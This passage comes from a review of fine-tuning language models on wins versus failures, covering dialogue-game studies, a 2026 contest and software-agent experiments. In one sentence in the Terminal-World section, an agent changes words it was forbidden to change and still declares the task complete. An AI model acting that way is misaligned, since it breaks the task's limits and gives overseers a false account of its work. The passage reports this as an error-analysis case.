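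The study doesn't establish why the larger model did better. It already completed most of the held-out games before fine-tuning, so it may have had less trouble with rules and formats and learned more about strategy from the transcripts. This is a guess, because the main comparison included only one model of this size and one training run on this data mix.

Horst and colleagues also trained Qwen-2-7B, a model from another family. They report the same pattern as for the smaller Llama, with the clemscore rising from 8.14 to 32.99 on the trained games and falling from 25.15 to 19.99 on the held-out games. However, these scores don't match the completion and quality figures printed next to them, which multiply to a held-out score of 16.1 both before and after training. The Qwen result is therefore poor evidence for a loss on held-out games, although the gain on the trained games is large by either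 calculation.

### What happened to other abilities

General question answering scores fell sharply for both sizes of Llama, entirely because of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. On that test, the 8B model dropped from 43.35 to 13.16 and the 70B model from 60.37 to 25.90. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the 8B model rose from 40.37 to 46.75 and the 70B model from 60.74 to 63.91.

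The trained models' low MMLU-Pro scores are more likely to be due to answers that the scoring program often couldn't read than to lost knowledge. It would be surprising if a short fine-tuning run on word games had erased most of a model's knowledge and left its reasoning intact. MMLU-Pro questions mostly have ten options, so a model choosing at random should score around 10%. One variant of the 8B model, which practised simple formatting exercises before the games, scored 1.70%, and the untrained Qwen model scored 0.42%, both far enough below chance to suggest a problem with the answer format.

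That is still a failure, because a model that can't give its answer in the requested form is less useful. It also fits the IFEval scores, which fell from 76.88 to 67.25 for the smaller Llama, from 85.16 to 79.38 for the larger one and from 59.16 to 53.87 for Qwen. I think the loss of instruction-following is better established than the loss on unseen games, and probably than any loss of knowledge.

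Horst and colleagues didn't find a dependable remedy for the drops in benchmark scores. When they mixed formatting exercises into the game data instead of putting them first, the 8B model's MMLU-Pro score rose to 31.99, but its IFEval score recovered only to 68.76. The same mixture lowered the 70B model's MMLU-Pro score further, to 18.30.

Some of the other averages rose slightly. On five tests of social and emotional understanding, the 8B model's average went from 57.16 to 59.51, but only because its score on one test, about what a character in a story knows, rose from 57.71 to 88.31. Its scores on the other four tests fell.

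### Adding the lost games back with DPO

The researchers used DPO to train on some of the failures they had thrown away. They started from the model already trained on wins and built two kinds of preference pairs.

The first kind of pair, of which there were about 10,000, matched a whole won game with a whole failed one from the same instance. The best version used one failure per win and took the failures from the ten best models. Most failures were lost games. Aborted games were included only for Wordle and its variants, because the SFT model already played nearly all the other games to completion. Neither kind of pair included PrivateShared, partly because the model had almost mastered it.

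In one Taboo example, the target word is "transit". The winning Describer begins with "Movement of people or things from one place to another", and the losing one begins with almost the same words. The first guess is "Migration" in the winning game and "Transportation", which is arguably closer, in the losing game. Whole-game DPO still treats everything in the winning game as preferable to everything in the losing one, even though the opening clues were about equally good.

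The second kind of pair compares only one turn. Both games share the same messages up to a certain point, and DPO trains the model to prefer the next message from the successful game over the next message from the unsuccessful one. There were about 86,000 of these pairs. This method assumes that every turn in a won game was a good move, which Horst and colleagues acknowledge may be false, particularly when players correct each other.

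Neither form of DPO beat SFT on the trained games. Whole-game DPO reduced the clemscore from 40.11 to 32.33 on trained games and from 22.53 to 19.50 on held-out games. For single-turn DPO, the published clemscores are 39.65 on trained games and 23.81 on held-out games, but they don't equal the product of the completion and quality figures. The scores Horst and colleagues gave in the first version of the paper, 33.29 and 20.96, do equal that product. With either set of scores, the single-turn model remained below SFT on trained games and below the untrained model on held-out games.

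DPO undid more of the larger model's gains. On the trained games, the 70B model fell from 53.60 after SFT to 36.92 with whole-game pairs and 38.68 with single-turn pairs, both roughly its starting score. Horst and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the cause may be "likelihood displacement", a known weakness of DPO in which training lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one.

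These results are evidence against the idea that adding failures always helps. They are weaker evidence about whether discarding failures was a good choice, because every DPO model had already trained on the filtered wins. The failures also came from other models, so they may not have included the mistakes Llama was likely to make.

### Learning from the model's own games

GRPO gave the best held-out result for the 8B model, raising the clemscore from 24.58 to 33.92. Scores on general question answering and IFEval barely changed. On the trained games, GRPO reached 24.89, far below the 40.11 from SFT. Horst and colleagues conclude that only GRPO produced learning that carried over to new games without harming other skills.

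The per-game results support a weaker version of this claim. They average out to a held-out clemscore of about 31, not 33.92, and much of the improvement comes from one game. In the version of Map Navigation where the player must draw a graph of the rooms in a strict data format, completion rose from 20% to 78%. Without that game, the held-out clemscore rises from about 27 to 30. Performance also improved on Adventure Game and Codenames but got slightly worse on GuessWhat.

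The gain on the trained games is even less secure. In Wordle with a critic, average quality rose from 50 to 100, but the completion rates suggest that the untrained model completed only two of 30 games and the GRPO model only one. The clemscore weights quality equally across games, however few were completed. Without the rise in this game, GRPO would have scored about 20.1, barely above the untrained model's 19.39. Scoring aborted games as zero also gives a small rise, from 19.2 to 20.8.

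GRPO and SFT training also differed in many ways at once. The GRPO model learned from its own games, while the SFT model copied games played by others. GRPO used failures and gave partial credit, such as for a partly correct drawing in ImageGame. In two-player games, the SFT model learned both roles, while the GRPO model trained in only one, usually as the guesser or the player who follows instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as its partner.

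GRPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 200 times smaller, and its training included a penalty for large departures from the starting model. A model that changes less tends to forget less, whatever data it trains on. These settings could explain much of why GRPO preserved the other skills, though they wouldn't explain the improvement on held-out games.

Running GRPO after SFT doesn't separate these factors either. The combined model scored 31.81 on the held-out games, but its score on the trained games fell from 40.11 to 24.30. PrivateShared's quality dropped from 97.13 to about 21, partly because the GRPO reward didn't include the questions about what the travel agent knows. Scores on general question answering and IFEval returned nearly to their original levels, with MMLU-Pro rising from 13.16 to 41.55. But the score on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning,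 fell from 54.13 to 29.24, below the untrained model's 50.57.

These are large changes for such cautious training. One possible reason is that GRPO began from a model that had already lost part of what SFT taught it. In tests before the DPO runs, two of three ways of merging the SFT changes into the model cut its clemscore by more than 13 points, and something similar may have happened here.

### The missing comparison

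No model in the study was trained with SFT on all the episodes, so the results don't isolate the effect of keeping only the wins. The untrained model allows a comparison only with no fine-tuning, and the DPO and GRPO models only with other training methods. The 20-point gain on the trained games could have come mostly from imitating stronger models, with the choice of wins adding little. It is also possible that including aborted games would have taught the model so many formatting errors that the gain disappeared.

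To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to train the same model on the same number of transcripts, from the same games and players, with and without the filter. They could then add the lost games but not the aborted ones, to see whether training on poor strategy does as much harm as training on broken rules. The experiment with the ten best models doesn't test this, because both of its datasets contained only wins.

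The losses in instruction-following raise the same difficulty. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of games might cause them even if the data included every failure, since imitation can limit a model's abilities whatever examples it imitates. Running SFT on the model's own wins would help show how much of GRPO's advantage came from the model learning through its own play.

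## What did the 2026 dialogue-game contest add?

The Playpen study couldn't separate the effect of keeping only wins from the effect of imitating stronger players. In 2026 the group behind it ran a contest on the same kind of games, and two teams published detailed accounts of training the same small model on wins. Their results don't separate the two effects either, but they show that the model mostly learned to get through a game without breaking its rules, and learned to play well in only some of the games.

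### The contest and its tests

The LM Playschool Challenge let teams modify any base model however they liked. The organisers recommended five Qwen3.5 models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, and measured each entry's improvement over its own base model. They suggested fine-tuning on successful trajectories as one idea to try. The goals were to play unseen dialogue games well and to preserve the model's original language abilities, according to the final call for entries, which SIGDIAL (2026), a research group on dialogue, circulated two days before the 5 July deadline.

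*Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, by Nan Li, whose entry was called "playornotplay", reports that the public part of the final tests had 72 game episodes and 430 questions from static benchmarks. The hidden part had 1,272 in-domain episodes and 360 out-of-domain episodes, which came from unfamiliar families of games. The static questions came from MMLU-Pro, BBH, IFEval, CLadder and EQ-Bench (a test of emotional understanding). The organisers combined these five results into a "statscore", using the same formula as the clemscore.

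The official in-domain score averages results on the 16 games and five static benchmarks listed in Li's breakdown. On this score, playornotplay improved from 13.41 to 41.17. On the games alone, it improved from 6.7 to 40.2.

Teams had only a public validation set for evaluating their models during development. Li's version contained 67 episodes across 14 games, with only three episodes for some games. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from this set, and nearly all come from a single training run.

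### Two teams, one small model

In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) began by training Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with success-only SFT on 20,202 episodes from 16 games. The share of episodes the model completed rose from 28.57% to 85.60%, and average quality rose from 41.70 to 53.46. Together, these gains raised its clemscore from 11.91 to 45.76, but its statscore fell from 44.02 to 39.74.

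Li started from the same model but used about 9,000 wins, with a cap of 700 per game. Completion rose from 30.95% to 84.19%, quality from 42.15 to 52.09, and the clemscore from 13.05 to 43.85. In a separate evaluation, the statscore after this step was 39.88. The two teams therefore got almost the same large gain and a similar loss, although one used less than half as much data.

Most of the gain came from finishing more games. If completion had risen as it did for Huq and Madhyastha but quality had stayed at 41.70, the clemscore would have reached 35.7. The rise in quality alone would have brought it only to 15.3.

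As in Playpen, the wins came from an archive of games played by many other models. The untrained model aborted about 70% of its games, so almost any correctly formatted games, including lost ones, might have helped it. Neither team tested this by training on the lost games in the same way.

### Playing validly and playing well

The rise in average quality is harder to interpret than the rise in completion. A game that a model never completes has no quality score, so it is left out of that model's average. In the hidden in-domain tests, the untrained model completed no episodes in seven of the 16 games, so its average covers fewer games than the trained model's.

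Games the untrained model could already complete offer a fairer comparison, and Li's finished model got much better at some of them. In Taboo, completion rose only from 93% to 100%, but quality rose from 8.63 to 47.78. In ImageGame, completion rose from 80% to 97.5% and quality from 12.03 to 71.46. Li's later training steps used only Wordle data, so SFT on wins probably produced most of these gains. They are real improvements in play, which is evidence against the simple view that models learn only formats from wins.

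The model did not improve in this way on other games. In ReferenceGame, it completed every episode before and after training, but its quality score fell from 45.56 to 43.33, not far above chance.

Wordle was the clearest failure. After SFT on wins, the model completed two of the three Wordle games in the development set and won neither, repeating earlier guesses about three times per game. In one game with the target "grind", the guess "crane" had shown that the R and the N were in the right places. The model correctly identified both positions but then guessed "ringer", which has six letters, and the Game Master aborted the game.

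One plausible reason for the difference is that good ImageGame instructions follow a regular pattern, which a model can copy. A good Wordle guess depends on working out which words the feedback still allows, and the transcript of a win may include the guess but not the reasoning behind it. After SFT, Playpen's 8B model also produced near-perfect drawings but won almost no Wordle games.

### Training on single turns

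Huq and Madhyastha next tried to improve the quality of play. They split the won games into 105,972 single turns, each containing the game so far and the next reply, and trained the model only on the reply. With all turns weighted equally, the clemscore rose only slightly, from 45.76 to 46.18. With unequal weights, it reached 53.32, as quality rose to 63.65 and completion fell slightly to 83.77%.

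The weights depend on a reply's length and formatting, not on whether the move was good. Each reply starts at 0.70, gains 0.15 if it is short, and gains up to another 0.15 if it is not empty and has no stray formatting markers. Most short replies got a weight of 1.00 and most long ones 0.85.

A seven-point gain is surprising for such a small difference. Three runs with these weights scored between 53.07 and 54.71, so the high score probably wasn't a fluke. But only one run used equal weights, and it may have scored low by chance. If the effect is real, brief replies may suit these games, since the weighting gave the model no other guidance about which moves to prefer.

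Huq and Madhyastha also came close to testing the outcome filter. In one run, they replaced the weights with ones based on the episode's outcome and included failed and aborted games as well as wins. This run scored 51.06, compared with 53.32 for the run on weighted wins. They attribute the lower score to noisy credit assignment, meaning that the result of a whole game is a poor guide to the value of each move.

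That is weak evidence for discarding failures. The gap between single runs is about two points, and the weighting formula changed along with the data. The run with failures also scored higher than the run on equally weighted wins. Both started from a model that had already trained on wins, so neither shows the effect of training on failed games from the start.

The finished model, Qwen-GuidePlay-2B, started from the first-stage model and trained on 30,000 of the weighted turns, plus 1,100 examples prepared with a larger model, Gemma-4-31B. Gemma rated 1,000 turns, and these ratings were used to adjust the turns' weights. It also wrote faulty versions of winning replies, for example with an added explanation or several moves at once, and the small model was trained to correct 100 of them. The correct answer was always the original move from a won game.

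The finished model scored 57.12, with a statscore of 42.68. A control model trained on the same 30,000 turns, without the extra 1,100 examples, scored 54.71 and 41.24. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the contest, although it again rests on one run of each. It suggests that a few deliberately broken replies can be useful when training teaches the model to correct them rather than imitate them.

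### Preference pairs

Li tried to repair the Wordle play with DPO, using pairs of replies to the same game history. The preferred reply came from a won game, and the rejected one was the same reply altered to repeat the previous guess or cut the word to four letters.

After the model was trained on 1,905 of these pairs, its clemscore across all 14 games rose from 43.85 to 46.83. It stopped repeating guesses but began to guess words that don't exist and to give two answers at once, and the Game Master aborted all three Wordle games. A second set of 1,906 pairs addressed these faults. A third step used 77 pairs from the model's own games, with the preferred reply in each pair chosen by how well the rest of the game went.

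Only the first step helped consistently. When Li repeated the sequence on a single machine, the first step again raised the score, by 1.49 points. The second step lowered the score by 1.31 points in the original sequence but raised it by 1.34 in the repeat. The third raised it by 3.00 in the original and lowered it by 2.07 in the repeat. After these steps, the model completed all three Wordle games in the development set without breaking any rules, but it still won none of them.

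Two software faults also let Li estimate the noise in these scores. Because of them, two planned training stages, one of them using GRPO, left the model unchanged. Li had therefore evaluated the same model three times, with scores of 43.35, 43.85 and 44.09. The scores varied by less than a point from evaluation alone, but separate training runs could differ by more.

Training on pairs of whole games lowered the score much more. Li matched 3,973 wins with lost or aborted games from the same starting point, and DPO on these pairs cut the score from about 44 to 12.35, slightly below that of the untrained model. The model began to write introductory remarks before its moves, which broke the format of several games. When Li used only wins by six stronger models, 1,337 pairs remained and the score was 25.76. Playpen's whole-game pairs had also lowered scores, but by much less.

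Li concludes that preference training works best when each pair isolates one decision that a program can check. The results fit that view, but the two kinds of pairs compared also differed in other ways. The single-turn pairs covered only Wordle and used artificial mistakes, while the whole-game pairs covered many games and used real failures.

One of Li's less prominent runs suggests that real failures can be useful too. Li took 500 turns from failed games, choosing the first turn that led to an error where there was one, and paired each with a successful reply from a similar point in the same game. Training the model that had learned from wins on these pairs brought its clemscore to 49.76, about as high as Li's whole sequence of Wordle repairs reached, with far fewer pairs. But this was only one run, and four other sets of pairs that Li tried on the nearly finished model all lowered its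 score.

### Undoing part of the training

In the last step, Li undid 15% of the total change that training had made to the model's weights, without further training, to try to recover some general ability. The development clemscore averaged 50.43 over two evaluations, compared with 48.52 before this step. In the official tests, the statscore was 44.14, almost the same as the untrained model's 44.24.

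The average was unchanged, but individual scores moved a lot in both directions. BBH rose from 0 to 30.47, while IFEval fell from 68.52 to 51.85 and EQ-Bench from 64.78 to 56.43. The untrained model probably scored exactly 0 on BBH because the scoring program couldn't read its answers, so part of that rise may come from a change in answer format. The drop of almost 17 points in instruction-following is larger than any that Horst and colleagues found for SFT on wins. Scaling down the changes also caused the model to again guess Wordle words of the wrong length and fail to complete any of the three games.

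### Models that could already play

The same recipe helped larger models little and sometimes harmed them. Li trained Qwen3.5-4B on 700 episodes that other models had won, and its clemscore fell from 40.75 to 24.36. In another run, Li trained the 4B model on 303 of its own wins, and it scored 35.06.

This result may not be evidence for training on a model's own games, because the second run also used fewer than half as many episodes and so probably changed the model less. Training on its own wins also didn't raise the model's score above the untrained 40.75.

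*Qwen3.5-4B LoRA SFT for the LM Playschool Challenge*, a model card (the page that accompanies a published model) by harshavaishnav, reports a milder result from another 4B project that used SFT on a dataset of successes. The clemscore went from 37.33 to 38.03 and the statscore from 52.07 to 48.07. The untrained model's clemscore here is more than three points below Li's figure for the same model, so a gain of 0.7 is indistinguishable from no change. The four-point drop in the statscore is close to what both 2B teams saw after SFT.

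Momentè and colleagues also trained 4B models on other players' wins, one role at a time. Training on either role of Taboo lowered the quality of play in the other role by about 13 points, though the model completed as many games as before. Imitating winners can therefore make a model that already follows the rules a worse player, at least in a role it wasn't trained on.

### Results on the hidden games

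The official results cover 11 entries. Each cell gives the base model's clemscore, followed by the entry's.

| Entry | Base model | Hidden in-domain | Hidden out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR sft-v1 | 2B | 13.41 → 46.57 | 3.72 → 15.62 |
| DAIR sft-dpo-v2 | 2B | 13.41 → 50.75 | 3.72 → 14.56 |
| CityUoL GuidePlay | 2B | 13.41 → 46.26 | 3.72 → 10.25 |
| playornotplay | 2B | 13.41 → 41.17 | 3.72 → 7.88 |
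| Bentel iter | 4B | 34.02 → 37.41 | 17.99 → 16.60 |
| Bentel iter_2 | 4B | 34.02 → 31.97 | 17.99 → 10.19 |
| Bentel iter_3 | 4B | 34.02 → 37.76 | 17.99 → 16.60 |
| LLP llp-final | 9B | 41.12 → 59.23 | 24.91 → 22.09 |
| Dialogue Architects | 9B | 41.12 → 43.12 | 24.91 → 23.37 |
| BSU-SLIM | 9B | 41.12 → 39.64 | 24.91 → 15.18 |
| SLED-BSU | 27B | 64.34 → 56.36 | 43.51 → 30.02 |

Every 2B entry improved on the unfamiliar games, and every larger entry got worse. The entries didn't all use success-only training, so these results don't show that it helps weak models and harms strong ones.

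GuidePlay used only winning moves as its targets, and playornotplay added preference pairs to SFT on wins. Li describes DAIR's first entry as trained with SFT alone, but DAIR may still have trained on failed episodes. That entry had the best out-of-domain score of the four and roughly matched GuidePlay on the in-domain tests. GuidePlay's extra stages therefore gave it no visible advantage over DAIR's SFT, although the official tests didn't include GuidePlay's own first stage for comparison.

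The evidence about how the larger models were trained is patchier. *Qwen3.5-27B-sft-ep1*, by Diginyx, describes a 27B model fine-tuned only on its own wins, using computers at the University of Michigan. This is probably the SLED-BSU entry, since SLED is a Michigan laboratory and no other entry used a 27B model. If so, a model trained only on its own wins lost 13 points on unfamiliar games. But Diginyx built the model to work with a second network that scores possible moves during play, so the official result may not reflect the fine-tuning alone.

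Two projects with 9B models took other approaches. *SCoRe-Qwen3.5-9B (PLAYPEN, single-player)* describes reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and −1 for an aborted game. myzleo, in *playpen-prm-9b*, left the playing model untrained and used a second model to choose among its possible moves. Neither card gives a team name, so it isn't clear which rows of the table, if any, belong to these projects. But because some projects used other methods, not all the losses among larger models can count as evidence about success-only training.

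The starting scores could also explain the pattern. The 2B model began at 3.72, so its score could hardly fall, while the larger models began between 17.99 and 43.51. Even after training, the best 2B entry remained below the untrained 4B model. Model size alone can't explain the pattern, because Playpen's 70B Llama improved on held-out games after SFT on wins.

The small development set doesn't seem to have misled the two 2B teams about familiar games. GuidePlay's score fell from 57.12 in development to 46.66 in the official public test, and playornotplay's fell from 48.70 to 38.92. But the untrained model's score also fell by about a fifth, from 13.05 to 10.67, so the drops probably reflect a harder final set of games. Li calculated that, across the 11 entries, public scores correlated strongly with hidden in-domain scores (0.93) but only weakly with scores on unfamiliar, out-of-domain games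 (0.30). A team that chose its final model by the public score therefore learned little about how that model would do on new games.

Li's game-by-game results also cast doubt on how general the 2B gains were. Three variants of Wordle, the game Li had targeted with extra training, accounted for more than 80% of the improvement on out-of-domain games. The average score over the other ten configurations, counting aborted games as zero, fell from 4.6 to 3.4.

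The ability to complete games didn't carry over either. The share of out-of-domain episodes that playornotplay completed fell slightly, from 35.19% to 33.08%. In a game called Chronicle it fell from 100% to 3.33%, and in Blackjack from 80% to 25%. The later Wordle training may have contributed to these drops, and no such breakdown is available for the other 2B entries. But the results suggest that the small model learned the rules and formats of particular games from the wins, and didn't get better at following the instructions of a new one.

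## For software agents, do successes alone beat all attempts?

None of the dialogue-game studies fine-tuned the same model on the same players' games with and without the failures. Researchers have run this comparison for software agents, with mixed results. Dropping the failures raised scores by about two points in some experiments, made no visible difference in another and lowered scores in two more. In one case, keeping the failures ruined the model. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in how much stronger the teacher was than the student, and from filters that selected attempts on more than whether they passed.

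A software agent opens files, edits them and runs commands, one step at a time, and finishes by submitting a patch (a set of changes to the code). If the patched code passes the tests, the episode counts as "resolved".

### Two early experiments

Filtering agent transcripts has some experimental support. *AgentTuning* (2023) collected GPT-4's attempts at several kinds of agent task and kept only those with a perfect score, except on one hard web-navigation benchmark, where it accepted scores of two-thirds or higher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered transcripts scored 1.96 on the trained tasks and 0.65 on others. The same model trained on unfiltered transcripts scored 1.34 and 0.47.

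In 2024, Renxi Wang and colleagues introduced Negative-Aware Training, which keeps failed attempts but labels them. Each training prompt includes an instruction to produce either a successful or an unsuccessful attempt, depending on which the example contains. After training, the instruction is always to produce a successful one. The model can then learn what good and bad attempts have in common, while associating the mistakes with the "unsuccessful" label. The Decision Transformer uses a similar idea. Wang and colleagues found that Negative-Aware Training beat training on successes alone, but they tested it on mathematics and question answering, not on software.

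### Five thousand successes and five thousand failures

Slinko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains ran the most informative comparison. They drew 5,000 resolved and 5,000 unresolved episodes from the SWE-smith dataset, whose transcripts came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on different combinations of these episodes and tested each model at least seven times on SWE-bench Verified. The untrained model's score comes from an earlier paper that used the same model and agent software.

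| Training data | Episodes | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 |
| Failures only | 5,000 | 28.5 |
| Failures only, harmful steps masked | 5,000 | 29.7 |
| Successes only | 5,000 | 30.9 |
| Successes and failures | 10,000 | 28.5 |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in the failures | 10,000 | 32.2 |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in both | 10,000 | 29.4 |

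Discarding the failures raised the score by 2.4 points even though it halved the training data, which supports the usual practice. But training on the failures alone raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, which is 90% of the gain from successes. A transcript that ends in a wrong patch still shows Claude searching a repository, reproducing a bug and writing edits in the correct format, and a model that starts at 7% can presumably learn a lot from that. Studies of mathematical reasoning have found something similar for solutions with wrong answers.

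Comparing 5,000 successes with 5,000 failures isolates the effect of the outcome better than comparing 5,000 episodes with 10,000, and it also gives a gap of 2.4 points. Slinko and colleagues trained the failures-only model three times, and the resulting models averaged 27.7%, 28.8% and 29.1%, all below the success-only model. Failures therefore do seem to be slightly worse training data.

Adding 5,000 successes to the failures to make the full mixture left the score at 28.5%, though it should have helped if failures are only slightly less useful than successes. Noise may be the reason. Slinko and colleagues found that two test runs of the same model could differ by up to 4.8 points, and that retraining with a different random seed changed the seven-run average by about 1.1 points.

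### Masking the harmful steps

Since most steps in a failed episode are sound, Slinko and colleagues tried to remove only the bad ones. Their training loss gives each step a weight, w:

loss = −(sum over steps of w × [sum over the step's tokens of log p(token | everything before it)])

Ordinary SFT sets every loss weight to 1, and an outcome filter in effect sets every loss weight in a failed episode to 0. Step rejection fine-tuning (SRFT) sets the weight to 0 only for harmful steps, using the same loss masking that training pipelines already apply to tool output. Suppose an agent edits the wrong file, sees a test fail and then undoes the edit. With the edit masked, the model learns to undo the mistake without being trained to make it.

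A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, was the critic that labelled the steps, which cost $660 for 5,000 episodes. It was prompted to imagine the shortest correct solution and to mark each step as good, unnecessary or harmful by comparison. Only the harmful steps were masked. The critic never saw whether an episode had passed its tests.

The critic was weak. Slinko and colleagues labelled 444 steps by hand and found that it caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and that 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. It flagged 7.1% of all steps in the failed episodes. If the error rates from the hand-labelled sample hold for the whole set, about 15 of every 100 steps in failed episodes were harmful, and the model still trained on roughly 11 of those.

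Masking still raised the failures-only score from 28.5% to 29.7% and the full-mixture score from 28.5% to 32.2%. The full-mixture score is then 1.3 points above that of training on successes alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. However, a new random seed can produce a difference of about that size, and Slinko and colleagues repeated the training only for the failures-only models. The masked full-mixture model and the successes-only model also solved the same share of issues, 45.8%, at least once in seven attempts. So if the gain is real, the masked failures made the model more consistent without increasing the number of issues it could solve.

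Also masking harmful steps in the successful episodes cut the score to 29.4%, below training on successes alone. The drop is surprisingly large, given that the critic flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those episodes. One possible reason is that harmful steps are rarer in successful episodes, so a larger share of the critic's flags there will be false alarms. Some flagged steps may also have helped the agent find the bug, even though they strayed from the shortest path. Slinko and colleagues don't explain the drop, and with a single training run it may be partly chance.

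### Tasks in a terminal

Three other projects trained agents to work in a terminal, where they type commands to process data, configure systems or write code. All three tested their agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 such tasks.

*Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.7-Max as the teacher and Qwen3.5-27B as the student. Some of its tasks involve one software project, while others require the agent to change one project using a second as a reference. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) both used DeepSeek-V3.2 to teach much weaker Qwen3 models, the first with a small dataset and the second with a very large one. Apart from years, the numbers in brackets are counts of training episodes.

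| Student and training tasks | Before training | All attempts | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, one project | 46.2 | 56.0 (35,100) | 56.4 (25,400) |
| Qwen3.5-27B, two projects | 46.2 | 53.2 (7,100) | 55.4 (3,500) |
| Qwen3-8B, small dataset | 2.2 | 15.7 (5,700) | 10.1 (2,300) |
| Qwen3-14B, small dataset | 4.5 | 21.3 (5,700) | 15.7 (2,300) |
| Qwen3-8B, very large dataset | 2.5 | 12.4 (264,200) | 5.1 (83,400) |

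For the 27B student, the filter made no difference on the one-project tasks but seemed to add 2.2 points on the two-project tasks, where the teacher failed about half the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks. That makes sense, since harder tasks put more failures into the unfiltered data. But the 2.2-point gain is only suggestive, because scores varied by two or three points across each model's six test runs.

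The smaller students did much worse without the failures, though the filter also removed most of their data. Cheng and colleagues partly separated the two effects by training on a reduced dataset of 2,300 attempts, the same size as the set of successes. The 8B model then scored 12.4, compared with 10.1 for successes only, and the 14B model scored 18.0, compared with 15.7. Dataset size therefore accounts for more than half of the loss from filtering. The remaining difference is two tasks out of 89 for each model, which is weak evidence that the failures were better training data than the successes.

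Some of those failed attempts may have actually succeeded. Cheng and colleagues gave four language models the transcripts of 300 attempts that had failed their tests, and the models judged by majority vote that 67.7% had completed the task. If the models were right, the tests rejected a lot of good work. But a transcript can look convincing when the result is wrong. In one episode from the same project's error analysis, an agent removed every formatting warning from a document and declared the task complete, although it had replaced words it was not allowed to change. The true share of completed tasks is probably lower than 67.7%, but many of the failed attempts at least came close.

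Pi and colleagues suggest that failed attempts expose the model to realistic errors and recoveries, and also that the filter discarded too much data. They didn't train on a random 83,400 attempts, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. Another of their results suggests that the type of task matters as well as the amount of data. Training only on unfiltered attempts at one of their two types of task, about 140,000 attempts, gave a score of 12.4, the same as the full dataset, while training only on about 124,000 attempts at the other type gave 6.2. If the filter kept more of the less useful type, it would have lowered the score even if failed attempts had no special training value.

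### When the unfiltered data doesn't help

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) started with a student that was already good at the job, Qwen3.5-9B, which resolved 59.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before further training. It resolved 58.8% after training on 16,000 unfiltered attempts, 58.2% after training on a random 4,000 of them, and 60.6% after training on a selected 4,000.

Training on the selected attempts also gave higher scores than training on random ones on two other benchmarks, by 47.7% to 44.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual and by 35.3% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The student, the training recipe and the number of episodes were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection. The 2.4-point gap on Verified is 12 issues out of 500 and could easily be noise on its own, but the agreement across three benchmarks makes it more convincing.

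Zeng and colleagues filtered the attempts with a verifier, a model they trained to judge patches without running them. They didn't use a test suite because running tests requires a working copy of each project's software environment, which takes substantial resources to set up. The verifier reads the issue and a known correct patch, then writes two to four questions that would help tell a correct fix from a faulty one. Separate agents search the repository for answers. The verifier then scores the patch from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the quarter of the attempts with the highest scores.

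Given one correct and one incorrect patch from SWE-bench Verified, the verifier ranks the correct one higher about 81% of the time. Because the verifier estimates the outcome, selecting attempts by its score is close to filtering by outcome, but taking the top quarter also favours patches whose correctness is easy to recognise. The researchers collected another 4,000 attempts with full software environments, and these gave similar results (60.0%, 48.3% and 33.9%). An ordinary test-based filter might therefore have worked about as well, although those attempts came from a different pool.

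The pool of attempts may have been unusually poor. The agent worked in a bare Linux system without the projects' dependencies, so it often couldn't have run the code it was changing. Four leading models scored 3 to 14 points lower when Zeng and colleagues tested them under these conditions. Zeng and colleagues don't name the model that made the 16,000 attempts, so it's unclear how much the student could have learned from it.

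*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports the largest difference in favour of filtering. GLM-4.6 worked through chains of linked pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) and then trained on its own attempts. Its average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before training. Training on unfiltered attempts lowered this to 0.205, while training on filtered ones raised it to 0.421, with 1,181 tasks in both cases. On SWE-bench, the model trained on unfiltered attempts fell from 0.608 to 0.090.

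Ordinary failures probably did not cause this collapse, since a model trained to imitate all of its own attempts should perform about as well as before. The unfiltered model also scored zero on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, which suggests that it had stopped producing usable actions. Perhaps the unfiltered set contained many broken or endless runs that rarely occurred in the benchmarks. Removing only those runs might have prevented most of the damage, but the study does not include that comparison.

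The filter also checked more than whether the code passed. GLM-4.6 itself compared each patch with the human developers' patch, checked it for bugs, missing requirements, security problems and damage to existing functions, and scored it from 0 to 1. Attempts needed at least 0.8 to pass the filter. GLM-4.6 also wrote comments, and the agent could revise its work up to three times in response. The filtered data therefore included attempts improved with feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

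The gain over the original model also comes entirely from one benchmark, SciCode, which tests scientific programming. The score there rose from 0.062 to 0.169, while the average across the other four benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.491 to 0.485. Filtering clearly protected GLM-4.6 from the bad data, but there is little evidence that training on its own successes improved it.

### Why the results differ

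The strength of the teacher relative to the student seems to matter most. A weak student gains from imitating a strong teacher even when the teacher fails, while a student that is already as good as its teacher can gain only from selecting the successful attempts. Slinko and colleagues' results fit this pattern at one extreme, and those of *daVinci-Agency* fit it at the other.

Wu and colleagues provide a more direct test. They took 35,800 existing transcripts from various agents and had Qwen3.7-Max attempt the same tasks again in reconstructed environments. They did not filter either set by outcome. The student model averaged 47.0 before training, 36.7 after training on the original transcripts and 52.1 after training on the new ones. The 15-point gap between the two training sets is far larger than any effect of filtering in the same study. Part of the gap may come from consistency, since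 a single model made all the new attempts.

The same data can also help one model and harm another. Training on SWE-smith transcripts raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7% to around 30%. *daVinci-Agency* trained GLM-4.6 on 66,000 examples from SWE-smith, and its score on the same benchmark fell from 60.8% to 40.4%.

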